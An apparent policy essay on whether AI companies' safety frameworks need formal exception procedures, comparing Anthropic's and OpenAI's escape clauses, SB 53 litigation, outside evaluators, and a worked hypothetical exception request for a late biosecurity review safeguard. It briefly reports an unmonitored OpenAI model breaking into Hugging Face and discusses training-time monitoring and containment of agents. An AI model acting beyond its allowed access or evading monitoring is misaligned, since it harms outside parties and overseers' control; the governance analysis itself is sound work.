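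Shortly before California sued, four advocacy groups made a broader argument under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. The groups allege that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent harm, because nobody knows how to control the models reliably. If that is right, a company could follow its framework fully and still endanger the public. California's allegation about OpenAI's internal policies is narrower and easier to test, because a court can compare the written policies with the company's records of how it ran its tests.

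## Whether AI safety frameworks need an explicit exception procedure

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written clauses that let them lower their own safety standards. These clauses mostly deal with rivals that are less careful, or with rewriting the rules altogether. Neither company appears to have published a procedure for a team to request a temporary exception to a single rule, with the possibility of refusal.

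### What the companies have written so far

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened the emergency clause in its safety policy. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version covered a far more ordinary situation, in which another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

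Version 3.0, from February 2026, handles rivals differently. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models. Sometimes it may decide to go ahead partly because its model's marginal risk is low, meaning that the model adds little to the risk other companies already create. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. They are more independent than a chief executive, but they approve an argument about risk rather than a waiver of a particular requirement, so the company may have no rule to return to afterwards.

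Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest version found, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic can therefore fall short of the recommendations without needing an exception. Its own plans include keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. Williams and Freund thought it unclear, under version 3.0, whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its unconditional commitments.

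Anthropic's policy on reporting violations mentions a "Policy Exception Form", so employees may already have some way to request an exception. But the name alone doesn't show which rules the form covers, who decides on requests, or whether the public learns the result.

Anthropic is more explicit about exceptions for its customers. It uses classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, and exempts some trusted users from them. A vaccine laboratory might need answers that Anthropic would refuse to give a stranger. In 2024 Anthropic described its planned vetting of such partners as a "compensating control", meaning that the vetting makes up for the weaker filter. Anthropic could also require a compensating control when one of its own teams can't meet a rule.

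OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim.

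The public announcement is a strength, but the clause has no end date. If the competitor later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would not have to restore its own. The test of overall risk is also weaker when several companies apply it. Suppose the least careful developer creates a 5% risk of catastrophe, and ten others each relax their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point. Each could argue that it had changed the total risk very little, but together they would roughly double it.

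| Document | When the clause applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, second version | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, and must press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | A decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk | Get the board's and the trust's approval of the Risk Report |
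| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Announce any adjustment and stay more protective than the rival |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The company finds that it hasn't adhered to the EU Code | Write and carry out a remediation plan |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and prepares a remediation plan if it finds that it hasn't adhered to the Code. This helps correct a failure, but it isn't an exception procedure because nobody has to ask before departing from the rule.

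OpenAI has also written a few exceptions into its rules under the Code. It considers every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if, for example, the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month. Built-in exceptions like these save paperwork and work well for situations the company can predict, but they don't help when a safeguard is unexpectedly late.

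In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it classified Astra as Critical, it had announced a rewrite but not published it. Outside organizations will be involved in the rewrite, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared by early November, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists none between 7 October and 9 November, so OpenAI can still add an exception procedure to the new text.

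### An exception needs a definite rule

A team can request an exception only to a requirement clear enough to break. OpenAI's main requirement for a High model is that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards, but OpenAI warns that the list isn't definitive. If the company drops one and decides that the rest are sufficient, it hasn't broken the requirement. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

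OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also call for strong arguments instead of fixed safety levels. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument.

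Safety cases could make exceptions less necessary, since a company that can't build one safeguard might show that another is adequate. But safety cases could also make departures almost impossible to see, because a company can rewrite the argument each time the facts get worse, much as the shuttle's managers did with the burned O-rings.

A company could prevent this by listing the assumptions behind each argument and treating a failed assumption as a departure. OpenAI does part of this under its governance framework by recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If the justification depends on a working monitoring system, a team that wants to run the model without that system should have to request an exception.

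### The case for a procedure

The argument for a formal procedure comes mainly from other industries, not from the companies' frameworks. Williams and Freund make a related point in defense of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. They think it "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed". An exception procedure would let a company be honest about missing one requirement without giving up the requirement.

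An exception procedure would also help distinguish choices from mistakes. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If so, this was an error of judgment, and the remedy is better forecasting and more cautious defaults. If a team had instead known the danger and skipped monitoring to save money, someone would have needed the power to stop it. Outsiders see an unmonitored model in both cases. If the company kept a register of exceptions, an investigator could check it for a request. Finding none would suggest a mistake or concealment.

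Teams will have reasons to ask for exceptions. OpenAI has made the new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The monitoring checks every token the model processes (roughly, a word or part of a word) and adds about 20% to the computing required, so a training run that would have taken 50 days takes about 60 on the same hardware. Sooner or later, a team that is ten days behind a competitor will probably argue that its run is harmless enough to go unmonitored.

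An exception would also leave the rule in place for the next model, whereas Anthropic's longer testing interval changed the rule itself. Exceptions would also provide better evidence for revising rules. Anthropic found its 2024 shortfalls by reviewing about a year of its own conduct, and concluded partly that it needed to track compliance better. A register of exceptions would have recorded each shortfall as it happened. If six of the next 12 releases needed an exception to the same rule, the company would know that the rule was unrealistic or that the company was spending too little on compliance.

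Finally, a company that had to ask before a release would need to decide what its rules meant before it knew which reading would be convenient. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, both sides could point to the same table in the Preparedness Framework. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase about long-range autonomy is in the neighboring column, which describes the risk. If OpenAI was unsure, it could have requested an exception in case the stricter reading was right. The Department of Energy similarly granted a waiver for the Los Alamos tool, which apparently didn't need one.

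### Objections

An exception procedure may make it easier to weaken safeguards. Williams and Freund raise this problem about Anthropic's old escape clause. If the company had kept its pledge to pause and then used the clause to avoid pausing, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk "even when it wasn't". Any team that wanted an exception would have the same incentive. The Navy's plans for its destroyers also show how a request for an exception can turn into a formality.

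A company can reduce this danger by refusing to accept a rival's conduct as a reason, and by publishing how many requests it refuses. If a sensible approver would turn down one request in five, the chance of granting the first 20 in a row would be

0.8^20 ≈ 0.01.

A record of 20 exceptions granted and none refused would therefore be a warning sign, unless teams had learned to submit only strong requests. Publishing the numbers wouldn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it would help outsiders notice when nobody was pushing back against exaggeration.

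The people who approve exceptions may also want the product released. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes final decisions and accepts any remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, but this helps only if the board learns of it in time.

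Outside reviewers would be more independent. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has argued that broad external review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund answered that the company could help create them. In November 2026 OpenAI reached agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will get access to some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

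These evaluators study models and safeguards, and OpenAI hasn't given them a vote on releases. They might not want one, because an evaluator that approved an exception would share the blame if it went wrong and would find it harder to criticize the company afterwards. They could still give a written opinion on each request, and the company would have to publish that opinion if it overruled them. NASA's rule that the people who bear a risk must consent to it is harder to copy, because the people who bear the risk of an AI model are often the general public, and no company official can credibly consent for them. A government body would be better placed to give that consent for the most dangerous exceptions.

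Some harms can't be undone, so an end date gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose that a security control cuts the yearly chance that someone steals a model's weights from 10% to 2%. If the control arrives three weeks late, the added risk is about

(0.10 − 0.02) × 3/52 ≈ 0.005,

or half a percentage point. That may look tolerable for a temporary exception. But a thief who copies the weights in the second week still has them after the exception expires, and can remove whatever safeguards the developer trained into the model. Where a harm would be permanent, the approver should compare the benefit of releasing three weeks early with the whole future cost of a theft. Some rules should admit no exceptions at all for this reason.

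Companies may also worry that a written request will be used against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes this worry realistic, because any prosecutor would want a signed document in which a manager accepts a known gap. The FAA got similar evidence from SpaceX's requests.

The legal risk of an exception depends partly on which document contains the rule. OpenAI has named its governance framework as the one it must follow under California's SB 53, while OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal obligations. An exception to a voluntary rule would probably not breach SB 53, as long as the company didn't mislead the public about it.

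For rules in the legal document, the company could write the exception procedure into the framework. A departure would then comply with the framework only if it had been approved. A company could abuse this by approving any exception it wanted, so the clause would need fixed conditions that an attorney general could check, such as a reviewer's signature dated before the release. Lawmakers could further encourage honest requests by setting lower penalties for recorded departures than for hidden ones.

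The hardest objection to an exception procedure to answer is that a company can amend its framework instead, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. At OpenAI, several executives can propose changes to the governance framework, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a board committee "for oversight", and the company can publish its reasons afterwards, as SB 53 allows. A team facing a deadline would have little reason to fill in a demanding exception request if an amendment were quicker and did not record a departure from the framework.

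A procedure therefore won't work unless weakening a rule takes longer than getting an exception to it. The US military's 1992 targets allowed less time for deviations than for routine design changes. An AI company could promise that any change loosening a rule would apply only to models released at least 60 days after it published the change, while stricter rules could take effect at once. The company could break or amend this promise too, but it would have to abandon a simple public commitment about timing instead of quietly editing a footnote.

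### A hypothetical request: a safeguard three weeks late

In this invented example, a company plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. A filter blocks most dangerous questions about biology, and a separate monitor flags users who keep trying to get around it. Under the company's framework, a human reviewer must look at every flagged account within an hour, at any time of day. The company has enough reviewers from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., but the night shift won't finish its training until 22 March.

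| Field | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Requester | Head of product |
| Requirement | Review of every account flagged for biological risk within one hour, before and throughout public release |
| Relief requested | No review between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., from 1 to 22 March |
| Reason | Two groups of trainee reviewers failed their final test and are repeating the course |
| Alternatives considered | Delay the release by three weeks, at a cost of about $40 million in revenue; release without any biology features |
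| Risk with the rule | A flagged user keeps access for up to one hour |
| Risk with the exception | A user flagged at night keeps access for up to 12 hours, and for six on average |
| Compensating measures | Suspend accounts flagged at night automatically; admit only customers whose identity the company has checked |
| End date | 22 March 2027 at 8 p.m. |
| Plan for compliance | Final test for the night shift on 15 March; trial shift on 18 March |
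| Other exceptions in force | One: because of a storage fault, the company deletes conversation records after six hours, until 31 March |
| Approving authority | The board's safety committee, with a written opinion from an outside evaluator |
| Record | Full file to the board, the evaluator and employees; summary to the public on the day of release |

In a trial, the monitor flagged about 50 accounts a day, and usually one of them was making a serious attempt. Over 21 days the company should expect about 21 serious attempts, 10 or 11 of them at night. Each of those nighttime users would have about six hours to keep trying if there were no compensating measures, but automatic suspension would cut off their access immediately. It would also suspend about 25 accounts a night, and usually all or all but one would belong to innocent customers.

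The other exception matters more than the requester thought. By the time a reviewer arrived at 8 a.m., the system would have deleted every record from before 2 a.m. Without them, the reviewer couldn't tell a serious attempt from a false alarm, and might restore a dangerous user's account. An official who saw only one of the two requests could reasonably have approved it.

The evaluator supports the request on condition that the company fixes its record storage first. If the committee agrees, the exception runs until 22 March. If the night shift isn't ready by then, the company must switch the model off every night at 8 p.m., and the team can't renew the exception with the same evidence. On 1 March the company announces that part of its review of biological misuse is late, that it is using stricter automatic suspensions in the meantime, and when the exception ends. It doesn't publish the hours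 without reviewers until the night shift has started, because that information would help an attacker.

The exception would also test an alternative to the rule. By 22 March the company would have suspended about 525 accounts at night and would know how many of those users had tried to return under another name. If automatic suspension had worked as well as a person, the company could propose changing the rule, with evidence it didn't have in February.

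**If the committee refuses it.** Suppose the monitor, rather than the night shift, is late. The company would still expect about 21 serious attempts, but it wouldn't know which accounts to suspend. It could search the records after 22 March and close the accounts it found, but couldn't take back any instructions the filter had failed to block. Checking customers' identities would deter some people, but nobody has measured how many.

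The committee refuses because the compensating measures depend on the missing safeguard. The company can release the model on 1 March with its biology features turned off, or wait until 22 March and lose the $40 million. The refusal and its reasons go into the register, and the evaluator gets a copy, so the team can't take the same request to a more lenient executive. The team may ask again if it finds a new way to detect misuse, but not merely because a competitor has announced a launch.

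### Rules that should admit no exception

OpenAI's promise to halt work on a Critical model is meant for the moment when the company most wants to continue, so allowing an exception would defeat the purpose of the promise. An exception to the requirement to protect the weights of a model that could cause mass casualties would also defeat the purpose of that requirement, since the company can't recover a stolen copy.

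The company also shouldn't be able to waive the tests that show how dangerous a model is. A team that hasn't run them can't fill in the fields on risk, so the approver would be accepting an unknown danger. No one should waive containment or monitoring for an agent that could attack other people's systems, either. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to object.

An AI safety framework should not allow exceptions to its requirements for accurate records and for protecting employees who report violations, because an exception procedure depends on both. It also should not allow exceptions to the rules that someone other than the requester decides and that every exception has an end date. Otherwise a team could ask first for an exception to the procedure and then for an exception to anything else. Legal requirements are separate, since a company has no authority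 to waive them.

The list of rules that allow no exceptions should stay short, because a company under pressure may amend such rules or silently break them. Anthropic's firm pledge to pause, which it later abandoned, might have belonged on such a list.

Even the strictest rules need an allowance for emergencies. Suppose criminals are using a released model to attack hospitals, and an engineer has an update that would stop them but hasn't been through the required tests. The company should be able to install it immediately and explain itself within a day, much as a pilot can break a flight rule to land a burning aircraft. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already has a fast track for decisions when a risk of severe harm develops quickly. An emergency clause could build on that, provided it covered only actions that reduce an immediate danger and not, for example, responses to a competitor's launch.
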